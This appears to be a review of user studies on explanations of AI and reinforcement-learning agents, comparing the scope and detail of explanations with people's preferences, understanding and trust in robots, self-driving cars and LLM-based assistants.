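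Repetition made explanations seem more detailed and complete but not significantly more satisfying. Blom and colleagues report no significant difference for repeated logic in their discussion, but their appendix shows significantly higher ratings for detail and completeness (p = 0.018 for both). In one scenario, the short explanation of a blizzard forecast listed four weather conditions in 24 words. The long one took about 300 words, mostly because it kept restating those conditions, and added in a footnote that together they make a blizzard likely. Across this scenario and a second one, completeness rose from 4.59 to 5.92 but satisfaction only from 4.92 to 5.24 (p = 0.083).

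Five people with a defence background gave similar answers. They all disliked repetition, but one found the system's definition of illegal fishing essential, because under it a ship could count as fishing illegally with no fish on board.

Consensus draws conclusions from facts and doesn't carry out a sequence of actions, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether scope matters. But it suggests why people might like policy explanations. The most useful additions connected separate facts to the conclusion, and an explanation of an agent's route or strategy often connects its moves to its goal. When it does, people may value the connection more than the wider scope.

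### Changing the amount while keeping the scope the same

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* compared explanations of different sizes that all covered the whole policy. Participants saw a maze of 20 by 20 squares and a decision tree that gave a player's move at every position. A complete tree gave each move directly, while a contrastive tree did so only where the player differed from another player, Alice, and otherwise marked the move as the same as hers. Participants had memorised Alice's rule, which was to go up in one half of the maze, down in the other, and stay put if something was in the way.

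For each tree, participants predicted the player's move from a marked square while the tree was still in view. Small trees had four or five end points, and large ones had nine or ten. Every participant used both kinds of tree in all four combinations of size. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 people for failing the practice questions, so the results come from people who were fairly comfortable reading decision trees.

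| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster predictions | Predictions felt easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | Complete (p = 0.002) |
| Small | Large | Complete (p = 0.004) | Complete (p = 0.011) |
| Large | Large | Complete (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |
| Large | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.68) | No significant difference (p = 0.23) |

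Complete trees did better on at least one measure whenever they were no larger than the contrastive ones. When the contrastive tree was about half the size, neither kind had a significant advantage. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% and didn't differ significantly in any combination. The researchers suspect that having to remember Alice's rule took effort, which cancelled out the benefit of a smaller tree.

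At the end, participants also said which kind of tree they preferred. An appendix lists a significant preference (p < 0.001), but the paper doesn't report which kind they chose, so its evidence for complete trees comes from speed and perceived difficulty. The study also didn't compare the trees with explanations of single actions, and the trees show what the player does but not why.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* kept the scope at one action and compared full explanations with shorter contrastive ones. In a computer test on 1,000 randomly generated agents, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten elements. The contrastive explanation can therefore be far shorter when an agent's reasons are complicated.

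The user study analysed answers from 104 people. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones and a third read none. In all six scenarios, the first two groups didn't differ significantly in whether they found the explanation too detailed, not detailed enough or about right. Their preferences between the two versions varied with the scenario, so more information about a single action was not reliably better.

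More information can also make an explanation worse. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment with 100 people in which larger explanations, with more repetition and more separate chunks of information, took longer to process and were less satisfying.

An explanation with a wider scope doesn't always give more detail. The global diagrams in *CausalXRL*, for example, left out the strength of each cause. One participant understood that this was because an average over many situations can mislead, but thought users might still want to know the general direction of each effect.

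How detailed an explanation seems also depends on what people think it covers. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested ways to stop people reading too much into explanations of an AI's predictions. Some explanations showed how much each input had mattered to a single prediction. People rated these same explanations as significantly less detailed when the interface also stated their scope. The researchers suspect that this made people more aware of what was missing. Ratings recovered when a conversational guide supplied further information. Similarly, in the 2018 study, an explanation of one action may have seemed incomplete mainly because it appeared next to an explanation of the whole path.

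### Explanations of a robot's route

Two studies of robots on grid maps come closer to comparing scope directly. The first, *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020), showed 100 people routes on three maps with several kinds of explanation. The table gives the length of the paper's example of each kind.

| Explanation | What it covers | Words |
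|---|---|---|
| Plain move | "We move east at grid 10" | 6 |
| Move with distance | The same move, because it leads to the shortest route | 13 |
| Move with flexibility | The same move, because it leaves the most flexible future route | 15 |
| Full list | All seven moves, without reasons | 49 |
| Critical moves | Four moves, without reasons | 39 |
| Critical moves with reasons | The same four moves, with distance and flexibility as reasons | 75 |

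A move is "critical" here if choosing a different direction at that point would change the expected result. Chen and colleagues expected people to like explanations that listed only the critical moves, but 57.7% preferred the full list and 26.3% preferred the critical moves. People may have wanted more detail, or they may have disliked the gaps in the route, since the shorter version in the example left out three of the seven moves and saved only ten words. People also tended to prefer explanations with reasons when the explanation covered a single move. When the reason was distance, 46% preferred the move with the reason and 38% preferred the plain move. When it was flexibility, the split was 48% to 32%.

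Chen and colleagues also report choices among four kinds of explanation that used distance, flexibility, critical moves or all three. People chose the move with distance 20.7% of the time, the move with flexibility 27%, the critical moves 23.7% and the critical moves with reasons 28.7%. If the explanations that participants saw were like the paper's examples, about 48% chose an explanation of one move and 52% chose an explanation of a path. The path explanations were several times longer yet had almost no advantage. This is a weak test of scope, because both path explanations left out moves and people disliked such omissions. But it suggests that a single move with a good reason can compete with a much longer account of the route.

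The paper doesn't report a direct choice between the plain move and the full list. That comparison would have changed the scope but kept the plain style, although the list was also eight times as long.

In the second study, *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback*, Boggess, Chen and Feng (2020) built a system that writes explanations to suit a user's preferences. Participants used drop-down menus to choose the explanation's scope (which part of the route it covered) and, separately, its level of detail. They also chose the robot's objective, such as the shortest or safest path, and the vocabulary. The researchers analysed data from 88 people.

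| Part of the route | People | Detail | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 67 | All information | 69 |
| Only highways | 15 | Important information | 19 |
| Single position | 4 | | |
| Only alleyways | 2 | | |

These choices are the best evidence here that people want a wide scope for its own sake. Participants could have asked for all the information about a single position, but hardly anyone did. At least 48 of the 88 must have chosen both "global" and "all information", because the two groups add up to 136.

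The result is limited because "global" meant the whole map rather than one region of it, and the explanations describe the robot's route, so people weren't asking how the robot would behave in every situation. They also had little reason to ask for less information, since the maps were simple and nobody was in a hurry. In all four menus, the most popular option was the one the paper lists first. If the menus used the same order, some participants may have accepted the first option without much thought.

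Participants could change their preferences between maps, and 53 did so at least once. On each map, they compared their personalised explanation with a basic statement of the robot's move. They were more satisfied with the personalised explanation (p = 0.012), but chose it only 57% of the time. At the end, 92% said they preferred the personalised kind overall. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people enjoyed having control. The gap between 57% and 92% also shows that a small advantage in individual choices can become a large majority when people are asked a general question at the end, which may also have happened in the 2018 survey.

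### A fair comparison of scope

The menu choices suggest that scope may have played a part in the 2018 result as well as detail, at least for people who wanted to know a route. To tell the two apart, researchers could use a pair of explanations like this one, for the agent standing below the forest:

| Scope | Explanation |
|---|---|
| **One action** | The agent will now move up by one square. This keeps it away from the monster and lets it reach the goal in eight moves. |
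| **A path of four actions** | The agent will move up three times, then right. This keeps it away from the monster and lets it reach the goal in eight moves. |

Both explanations have 25 words and give the same reason, consequences and horizon. The second still gives more information about what the agent will do, which is unavoidable with a wider scope.

Researchers could then add the same detail to both: "Entering the forest costs a small penalty, but the monster catches the agent in one run out of four if it goes right first." This makes each explanation 49 words long. If people chose the path explanation in both the short and the long pair, that would show a preference for scope. If they split evenly within each pair but preferred either long version to either short one, that would show a preference for detail. Complexity matching instead predicts that the extra sentence helps the path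 explanation more than the explanation of one move.

The same test should include squares where the next move is obvious, as it usually was in the 2018 study, and squares where it is surprising. On open ground with no monster nearby, people might prefer the path explanation because the one-action explanation gives them no new information. Beside the forest, where the agent seems to choose a penalty for no reason, they might like the one-action explanation just as much.

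A third version could describe the agent's behaviour across many states, beginning "When the monster is close, the agent goes round." That sentence has nine words, like the first sentence of the other two versions. The number of moves to the goal depends on where the agent starts, so "in eight moves" in the second sentence would need to change. Replacing it with "safely" in all three versions would keep them equal.

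## Do people understand more from the explanations they prefer?

Even a perfectly controlled survey of preferences would show only which explanations people think help them. Gyevnar and Towers argue that subjective ratings measure users' opinions, not how well an explanation works in practice. Users' satisfaction with an explanation does not always match their performance, as Septon and colleagues found in their Pac-Man study. Other researchers have also measured both, but they mostly varied an explanation's form (such as text or a diagram) rather than its scope.

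### One driving policy in four forms

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, compared four ways of explaining a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each explanation covered the car's whole policy, across many states, and gave the same rules:

- a decision tree, three levels deep
- a paragraph of text that a template produced from the tree
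- a modified text with simpler wording and indentation
- a program, written as a set of if-else statements

The researchers took the tree from a collection of driving policies that people had specified. The car followed the tree exactly, so all four explanations were accurate and complete.

The 231 participants, recruited online, each saw only one kind of explanation. They first watched a one-minute video that ended with the car either reaching a finish line or crashing. They then watched four short clips, predicted what the car would do next in each, and rated their confidence. After receiving the explanation, they answered the same four questions again. Finally, they filled in a questionnaire on usefulness, ease of use, attitude, trust and intention to use.

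One measure of understanding combined the predictions with the confidence ratings:

score = Σ c_after δ_after − Σ c_before δ_before.

Here δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, c is the person's confidence from 0.2 to 1, and each sum covers the four questions. Someone who answers a question wrongly with confidence 0.6 and then correctly with confidence 0.8 gains 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 points. Someone who is right both times but becomes more confident also gains points, so the researchers counted correct answers separately.

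People with the tree got about 1.26 more of the four questions right than people with the modified text (p < 0.001), and 1.14 more than people with the basic text (p < 0.01). These estimates adjust for how many questions people got right before they saw an explanation. On the combined score, people with the tree scored 2.52 points higher than people with the modified text, and people with the program scored 1.41 points higher than people with the modified text (p < 0.05).

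The ratings favoured text, though not on every measure.

| Rating | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | Modified text above the tree (p < 0.05) and the program (p < 0.001) |
| Ease of use | The tree and both texts above the program (p < 0.001) |
| Intention to use | Modified text above the program (p < 0.05) |
| Trust | None |

Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that people find text more usable but are better at predicting what the car will do with a tree. The mismatch is clearest for the program, which people rated below the modified text on three measures even though they scored higher with it. For the tree, the mismatch depends on the usefulness rating alone, because people found the tree about as easy to use as the texts. Each participant saw only one explanation, so none of them chose between explanations. The questionnaire items referred to "this explainable agent", so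 people who disliked the car's driving may have rated its explanation low too.

### First impressions and experience

People who saw the car reach the finish line in the opening video had a better attitude towards the agent than people who saw it crash (p < 0.05), although both versions showed the same policy. The video had no significant effect on understanding, as measured by the prediction score, or on usefulness, ease of use or intention to use. One test suggested an effect on trust, but the data didn't meet its assumptions, so the researchers drew no conclusion. They also cite a study by Vered and colleagues in which people who first saw an agent fail made less accurate decisions, so a bad first impression may do more harm in other tasks.

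Experience with computer science mattered more, though only 46 of the 231 participants reported any. The more experience people had, the less they favoured text over the program on usefulness, attitude and ease of use. The tree's lead over the modified text in people's scores was also an estimated 2.16 points smaller for those with little experience. The reported lead was 2.52 points, but the paper doesn't give separate scores for beginners, so they may have gained little from the tree or still done much better with it.

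Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no significant difference to their ratings or predictions. Designers therefore can't assume that someone who claims to learn visually will understand more from a diagram.

### Eight conditions in a question-answering task

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared a wider range of explanations. Their 286 participants read short paragraphs about imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions that required common sense. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question. It was wrong on five of the 14 main questions, and on those questions its explanation supported the wrong answer. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand and assigned each participant to one of eight conditions.

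Afterwards, participants rated how well they had understood the explanations and could use them. Their answers to the 30 questions were added up to give a score between 30 and 210, which the researchers call explainability. A separate questionnaire measured trust.

| Condition | What participants saw | Explainability | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A sentence on what would have to change for the second-likeliest answer to be right | 177 | 64.7 |
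| Case-based | Three similar examples with their answers | 172 | 66.2 |
| Templated language | A sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 63.5 |
| Feature importance | A relevance score for each feature | 167 | 61.8 |
| Crowd-sourced | The percentage of experts who chose each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | A flow chart with three true-or-false checks | 164 | 61.0 |
| No explanation | Only the suggested answer | 158 | 63.1 |
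| Probability scores | The probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

People rated probability scores significantly lower than every other explanation, and rated only counterfactual explanations significantly higher than no explanation. But the eight groups didn't differ significantly in trust, how many questions they answered correctly, how long they took, or how often they accepted the agent's advice. So there was no evidence that the highest-rated explanation led to better decisions.

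Individual ratings were slightly more informative. People who gave higher explainability ratings trusted the agent more (a correlation of 0.56) and answered a little more accurately (0.15, p = 0.01). A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy between people. The correlation also doesn't show that the explanations improved accuracy, although Silva and colleagues write that explainability improves performance. Participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question and filled in the questionnaire at the end, so those who had done well may have rated the explanations more highly because of it.

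The experiment couldn't test whether people learned an agent's policy. Participants were told in the instructions that a different agent answered each question, so they had no reason to look for a pattern in the answers.

### When preference and performance agree

People sometimes prefer the explanations that help them most. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), 30 people directed a self-driving car through a simulated city full of roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant recommended a direction and explained why with a sentence, a decision tree or a map of the important parts of the scene. About 30% of the recommendations were wrong. Participants ranked the sentences well above both alternatives (p < 0.001) and also made fewer mistakes with them (p < 0.05).

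Different tasks may explain why this result differs from that of the highway study, where people made better predictions with a tree than with text. In the city study, participants had to spot bad advice. The researchers had trained them to recognise irrelevant reasons, such as a mention of the weather, which may be easier to notice in a sentence than in a diagram. In the highway study, people had to find the rule that applied to a new scene, and a tree lets them follow one branch and ignore the others.

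The explanations also differed in scope. Each city explanation covered one decision, while the highway explanations covered a whole policy. Text may work well for a single reason but badly for a set of branching rules. If so, an experiment that presents both scopes as text, to keep the form equal, would put policy explanations at a disadvantage on tests of understanding. To find out, researchers would need to test each scope in each form.

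In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, most of the ratings participants gave explanations didn't correlate with how accurately they identified an agent's goal, and their confidence correlated with accuracy only weakly. Participants were most accurate with Dataset Similarity Explanation (53.0%), which they also rated highest. But the method that shows expected future rewards came second for accuracy (34.9%) and last on every rating. Both methods explain an agent's long-term decisions, so time horizon doesn't account for the gap in their ratings.

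### Explanations written by a language model

Two studies from one line of research examined preference and understanding in the same setting. A medic and an engineer, both AI agents, search a grid of 20 rooms for victims, some of whom lie under rubble. Some agents explore every room before clearing rubble or rescuing anyone, while others deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. Each explanation covers one action but often mentions the agent's strategy.

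To produce an explanation, the researchers first train a decision tree to imitate the agent. They then extract the rules that lead to the agent's action in its current state, which they call the decision path, and ask a large language model to explain the action from those rules. They compared these path-based explanations with three others:

- State-based explanations, which a language model wrote from examples of the agent's states and actions.
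- Template explanations, which listed the rules on the decision path in words, without a language model.
- Expert explanations, which a person who knew the task well wrote.

In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked 40 people which of two explanations helped them more to understand the agent, and collected 1,106 choices. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues asked 29 people, mostly university students, to make similar judgements and to predict the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The table compares path-based explanations with each alternative.

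| Alternative | Preference in 2023 | Preference in 2025 | Predictions in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-based | Path-based | No significant difference (p = 0.28) | Path-based better (odds ratio 18.14) |
| Template | Path-based | Path-based (p < 0.001) | Path-based better (odds ratio 4.01) |
| Expert | No preference for the expert's | Expert's (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.455) |
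| No explanation | Not tested | Not tested | Path-based better (odds ratio 14.15) |

The odds ratios in the table follow the 2025 paper's appendix. The main text assigns the same three numbers differently, with 14.15 for the comparison with state-based explanations, 18.14 for templates and 4.01 for no explanation. The appendix is probably right, because it assigns 14.15, which has the smallest standard error, to the comparison with no explanation. That comparison should have the smallest standard error because it had the most data, since participants made a prediction without help before every explanation. Path-based explanations were significantly better than all three under either assignment.

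An odds ratio of 14.15 is very large. If people predicted correctly half the time without an explanation, they would be right about 93% of the time with one. But the estimate is imprecise because there were only 29 participants, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 6 to 33.

People's preferences did not closely match how well they predicted. In the 2025 study, people liked state-based explanations about as much as path-based ones but predicted far worse with the state-based ones. They also preferred the expert's explanations to the path-based ones but did not predict significantly better with them. This last result is less certain, because the test used only the 16 cases in which a participant was right with one kind and wrong with the other. Its p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of ten to six, and only a split of at least 13 to three would have been significant.

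State-based explanations may have appealed to people because they matched what people already believed. The researchers checked 20 ambiguous situations in which an exploring agent took the same action a rescuing agent would have taken. The state-based explanations never identified the exploring strategy, while the path-based ones did 90% of the time. Without the decision path, the language model tended to produce explanations in which the agent would go straight for rubble and victims. In a small follow-up to the 2023 study, ten people often assumed the same thing. An explanation that confirms a mistaken belief can feel helpful and still lead people to predict the agent's behavior incorrectly.

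### How well people spotted false statements

Language models sometimes state false information as fact. In the 2023 study, half of the state-based explanations contained a false fact or faulty reasoning. Participants could see what the agent did next, so they had a way to check the explanations, but the errors made no significant difference to which ones they preferred.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues asked participants to mark anything incorrect. The marks were not significantly related to the actual errors (odds ratio 1.62, p = 0.609), and the researchers conclude that people can't reliably detect false statements. The data give no evidence that people can detect them, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, about 0.26 to 10, is too wide to show how poor they are at it.

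In interviews, even some participants who acknowledged that a state-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy liked it at least as much as the alternative, because it could have been true of some other agent. Perceived errors were linked to worse predictions in the comparison between path-based and expert explanations, but real errors had no significant effect on predictions in any comparison.

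People in a preference survey can therefore favour a wrong explanation. Omissions may be even harder for them to notice, because an explanation that only leaves something out contains no false statement. For example, the 2018 method could leave out the risk of meeting the monster.

### People may ignore explanations they dislike

One argument for surveying preferences is that an explanation helps only if people use it. Responses from some participants in the highway study support this. One described the program as "functionally useless" for the task. Another, who was given a text explanation, ignored it altogether and claimed to be "better with visual learning". The high mental demand of reward bars in the tank game suggests that effort may also put people off.

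The reply is a reason for designers to care about preference, but not to treat it as a measure of understanding. Participants rated the program poorly and still scored higher with it than with the modified text, so enough of them must have used it. But they were in a paid study and had been asked to make predictions, whereas a driver with other things to do could easily stop reading.

The second experiment by Silva and colleagues in the simulated city compared three versions of the assistant. After each junction, participants said whether they wanted more explanations of the same type. One version followed these preferences, another chose types at random, and a third balanced each person's preferences against how well they performed with each type. People made fewer mistakes with the balanced version than with the one that only followed their preferences or the one that chose at random (p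 < 0.05). They also felt that the balanced version accommodated their preferences better than an assistant that didn't adapt to them.

Preference matters more when more people would skip an explanation they don't like. In an invented example, drivers predict a car's behaviour correctly 50% of the time without help. A diagram of the car's policy raises this to 80% for drivers who study it, but only a third do. A sentence about its next action raises it to 65% for drivers who read it, and two thirds do. Averaged over all drivers, each explanation adds 10 percentage points. If slightly more drivers studied the diagram, it would be the better choice, even if most still preferred the sentence.

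None of these studies measured how often people skip an explanation when reading it is optional. Researchers could measure this by putting whole-policy and next-action explanations behind a button, counting how many people open each, and then testing how well everyone predicts the agent's behavior, including people who never pressed the button.

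## What scope and detail do to trust in robots, vehicles and software agents

People who understand an explanation still have to decide whether to rely on the agent. Researchers disagree about whether explanations with wider scope or more detail make people more willing to rely on it, and about whether the extra trust is appropriate. Few studies have varied scope, while more have varied the amount of detail or compared an explanation with none. Several measured only self-reported trust.

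### Adding the route to a guide robot's warnings

In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) varied something close to the scope of explanations while testing a four-legged robot designed to guide blind and visually impaired people. A camera detects obstacles, and a planner supplies the next points on the robot's route. A language model turns this information into short spoken messages, such as "Chair on left, moving right."

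Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other 10 wore eye masks. Each person followed the robot along a corridor in both directions under three conditions, then rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the robot from 1 to 5.

| Information in the messages | Time between messages | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 3 seconds | 3.30 | shown only in a chart |
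| Obstacles and route | 3 seconds | 3.74 | 3.81 |
| Obstacles and route, using more camera images | 2 seconds | 3.26 | 3.49 |

The first two conditions give the best comparison of scope, because the timing was the same and only the second included upcoming turns. People were more satisfied when they heard about the route, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons (uncorrected p = 0.023). Trust differed significantly across the three conditions overall (p = 0.034), but the researchers report no significant difference between any two. The clearest result was that people were significantly less satisfied with the route messages when they came every two seconds instead of every three.

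The messages were short in every condition, which helps separate scope from length. The paper's examples for the first two conditions are both nine words long. But both include an instruction to continue forward, so the two kinds of message may have been nearly identical on a straight stretch of corridor. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect of the wider scope.

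Satisfaction and trust were very closely correlated (0.949). Young and colleagues take this as a sign that better explanations are critical for increasing trust. However, people who give generous ratings on one questionnaire tend to do so on the next. The trust questionnaire also covered how well the robot communicated, so the two measures overlapped.

The study didn't test whether the trust was appropriate, and some details suggest it may not have been. The messages about the route sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there, and some participants had minor collisions with walls or support beams, which the system couldn't detect. Both of the blind or visually impaired participants said the definite wording made them trust the robot, and one said it "wasn't guessing", but they couldn't tell from the wording whether a turn was really there.

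A message about the route at least lets people check whether the robot moves as predicted. Participants reported more trust after the robot made a movement they had been told about in advance, and one was less satisfied after noticing a mismatch. A wider explanation could therefore lower trust when it turns out to be wrong. That loss of trust may be unwarranted, because the robot can follow a good route while the language model describes it badly.

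### More detail about what a robot infers

A second robot study kept the scope the same and varied the detail. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, had 25 people use a joystick to control a robot arm that also moved partly on its own. The robot inferred which object the person wanted and helped to reach it. The arm's movement was a blend of the two:

u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r,

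where u_h is the person's input, u_r is the robot's own action, and α rises as the robot becomes more confident about the target. If the robot infers the wrong target, the person has to steer against it. The researchers tested four ways of showing what the robot had inferred.

| | Less detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|
| **On a screen** | A box around the likeliest object | Boxes around all the possible objects, with confidence scores |
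| **Spoken** | The name of the likeliest object whenever it changes | The name and confidence score of each object above 40% |

Participants used all four displays, and a version without feedback, to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling. All four displays significantly increased the share of time that the robot had inferred the right target, and the robot changed its inference less often. The displays didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure.

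Trust rose significantly only with the single box in the recycling task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. A similar rise with the same box in the shelving task, from 4.40 to 5.28, wasn't significant after correction. The more detailed displays produced no significant increase in either task. If people's trust had closely matched how well they and the robot worked together, all four displays should have raised it by similar amounts.

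Preferences also changed with the task. For shelving, 52% preferred the screen with all the confidence scores and 24% preferred the single box. For recycling, where the table was more cluttered, 16% preferred the scores and 48% the single box. One participant liked seeing the numbers during the first task but didn't look at them during the second. Showing all the scores didn't significantly increase trust even in the shelving task, where most people preferred it.

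### What passengers want to know

Passengers in a self-driving car don't have to drive, so they may have more time for explanations. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) asked 17 people to watch six 30-second videos filmed through a windscreen. Two showed a crash, two a near-crash and two an ordinary drive. Participants believed the car was driving itself. They could type questions to it, but a hidden researcher wrote the answers. Participants asked more than 300 questions, which the researchers sorted into five groups.

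| Subject | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The car's surroundings and condition | 15.5% | What the speed limit was |
| Possible causes of an event | 18.5% | Whether rain had affected the brakes |
| Challenges to a decision | 18.5% | Why the car had thought it safe to speed |
| Repairing trust | 23.9% | Whether anyone was hurt |
| What the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | Whether heavy traffic makes driving harder |

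Questions in the last group are the closest to requests for a global explanation of the policy, since many of them went beyond the event in the video. Most of the other questions were about something that had just happened. This gives some support to researchers who favour explaining single decisions, but the videos encouraged such questions because four of the six showed a crash or near-crash. People had few questions of any kind about the ordinary drives.

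Participants also moved from one subject to another, asking an average of three or four follow-up questions for each main question. One person first asked why the car had changed lanes, then whether another car had hit it, whether it could have chosen a different lane, and whether it had been driving too slowly. An explanation with a fixed scope would have answered only some of these questions.

The researchers chose the label "repairing trust" for questions that a worried passenger might ask for other reasons, and they didn't measure whether the answers restored anyone's trust. In a second study, 83 people watched videos of only crashes and near-crashes. Those who read a written explanation and could then ask questions understood the events better than those who only watched the videos or who could ask questions but had no written explanation. But the written explanations and the comprehension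 test drew on the same expert notes about each video, so people may have found some of the answers in the text. The researchers measured understanding and workload in this study, not trust.

### Whether explanations make passengers trust a car

People expect explanations to increase their trust. In a survey reported in *What's Happening* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025), 27 of 30 people thought they would trust a self-driving car more if it explained its actions. Experiments that measure trust have had less consistent results.

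In *Tactical-Level Explanation is Not Enough* (2023), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested explanations of lane changes. Tactical decisions are manoeuvres such as overtaking, rather than choosing a route or making small steering movements. The researchers divided 30 drivers into three groups of ten. The first saw an indicator, the second received an explanation, and the third received an explanation and could confirm the lane change. The explanation alone had little effect on trust and led to worse decisions. Trust rose when drivers could confirm the change, but this option improved some aspects of their decisions and harmed others.

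The experiment varied whether drivers had an explanation and whether they had a say. It did not compare explanations of different levels, such as one of the lane change and one of the whole route, so it did not test whether drivers need an explanation with a wider scope, which the title might suggest. With ten people in each group, it could also have missed a moderate effect on trust.

Other studies have distinguished between explaining what a car is doing and explaining why. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, cite earlier research in which giving the reason for an action improved understanding and trust more than describing the action alone. Adding the reason makes the explanation more detailed, but it still covers only one action.

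Luo and colleagues built a system that adjusts this kind of detail to the situation. Passengers hear nothing while the car drives steadily, a description when it turns ("Turn right ahead"), and a description with a reason when it brakes suddenly for a pedestrian. A screen also shows a map, text and a view from above. The researchers report that the system raised trust by over 8% on average across ordinary driving, low visibility and emergency braking, and by over 30% in ordinary driving.

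The study tested the voice, the screen and the reasons together, so these figures don't show whether hearing the reasons increased trust. The largest gain came in ordinary driving, when passengers should have heard the least, so the screen may have been responsible. If the three situations had similar starting levels of trust and counted equally, a gain of 30% in one and about 8% overall would also mean that trust fell in at least one of the other two.

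A fuller explanation also contains more that can be wrong. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, Kaufman (2025) found that errors in describing a car's actions or the reasons for them affected trust differently depending on the driving situation. In a separate experiment on an AI coach for racing drivers, Kaufman compared types of information and ways of presenting them. The results favoured explanations that suit the task and don't give learners more than they can take in.

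Hamid and colleagues tested whether passengers would trust a car less if they heard fewer messages. In virtual reality, 41 people rode in a car while watching the road, using a phone now and then, or watching a video. In one version, they heard a recorded message at every event. In the other, the message came at once, 20 seconds later or not at all, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. Passengers found the selective version more appropriate and much less disruptive, but their trust didn't differ detectably between the two.

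Both versions used the same recordings, so this experiment varied whether and when explanations were given, not their scope or wording. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) had already varied timing and how much a car did without the driver's permission, and found that timing mattered. An experiment on scope would therefore have to give both kinds of explanation at the same moment. This is difficult because an explanation of a route is most useful before the journey, while an explanation of sudden braking can't be given until the reason to brake arises.

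### Noticing when an update makes an agent worse

Trust in an agent can become misplaced when developers update its policy. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested which demonstrations help people notice a harmful update. They recruited 308 people and analysed data from 280.

The agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. A blue ball was worth 4 points and a green one 2, while a red ball cost 2 points, lava 3 and each step 0.1. In each of five rounds:

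1. Participants watched the agent play on one board.
2. They corrected any moves they disagreed with.
3. From a set of policies trained in advance, the program selected the one that best matched all their corrections so far.
4. Participants saw the old and new policies play side by side.
5. They chose which policy to keep.

A control group skipped the last two steps and received every update automatically. In this group, 74% of the updates improved the agent's score on the board where the person had made corrections, but only 65% improved its average score across 18 boards. People who assumed that their feedback had improved the agent's average score would have been wrong about a third of the time.

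The other groups saw the two policies on the board they had corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the policies' scores differed most. The table compares the first and last of these groups.

| | Same board | Board with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices for helpful updates, judged on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Correct choices for harmful updates, judged across 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

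With the same board, people made the wrong choice about most of the harmful updates, which is worse than chance. The program had selected the new policy because it agreed with corrections people made on boards like this one, so it was likely to look good there, and the problem appeared only on other kinds of board.

People didn't seem to notice that the familiar board was a poor guide. Average satisfaction did not differ significantly between the same board (4.98) and the board that differed most (4.90). The group that saw the same board agreed more strongly that the demonstration had shown how their feedback changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55, p = 0.042).

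Solomon and colleagues also measured reliance on the agent by having participants choose, in a final round with a cash bonus, whether to play themselves or let the agent play. More people chose the agent after seeing the largest differences than after seeing random boards (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test). Those who saw the largest differences also chose the agent more often than the same-board and control groups, but not significantly (p = 0.068 and 0.078).

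The better evidence of appropriate trust is that, among participants who had seen the largest differences, those who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who played themselves (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such pattern. This doesn't show that they were right to let the agent play, which depends on whether it would have scored more than they did. On average, participants in every group thought the agent was worse at the game than they were.

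All the demonstrations had the same scope, a game on one board, and differed only in the situation chosen. As in the earlier studies where people chose between Pac-Man agents, a carefully selected situation helped people judge a policy. The same-board demonstration explained well what had changed in one place but was a poor basis for trusting the agent elsewhere, which supports the argument for showing behaviour across many states.

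The method has two weaknesses outside the laboratory. To find the board with the largest difference, the program has to score both policies according to the user's preferences, and a developer who could do this reliably could tell the user which policy was better. The selected board can also mislead. Suppose a new policy gains one point on each of 17 boards and loses five points on the eighteenth. It is 12 points better overall, but the user would see only the board where it is worse.

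### Approving a plan or approving each step

Software agents based on language models can show a person a planned sequence of actions before they begin, or ask for approval before each action. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied both approaches with 248 people and an assistant based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which far more capable models have since replaced. The assistant did six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, repaying a credit card, setting an alarm and booking a flight.

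One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Participants then said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result, and later whether they trusted the way the assistant had carried it out to do so. The researchers counted trust in a plan as calibrated if a person trusted a plan that deserved full marks or distrusted one that didn't, and they applied the same rule to the results.

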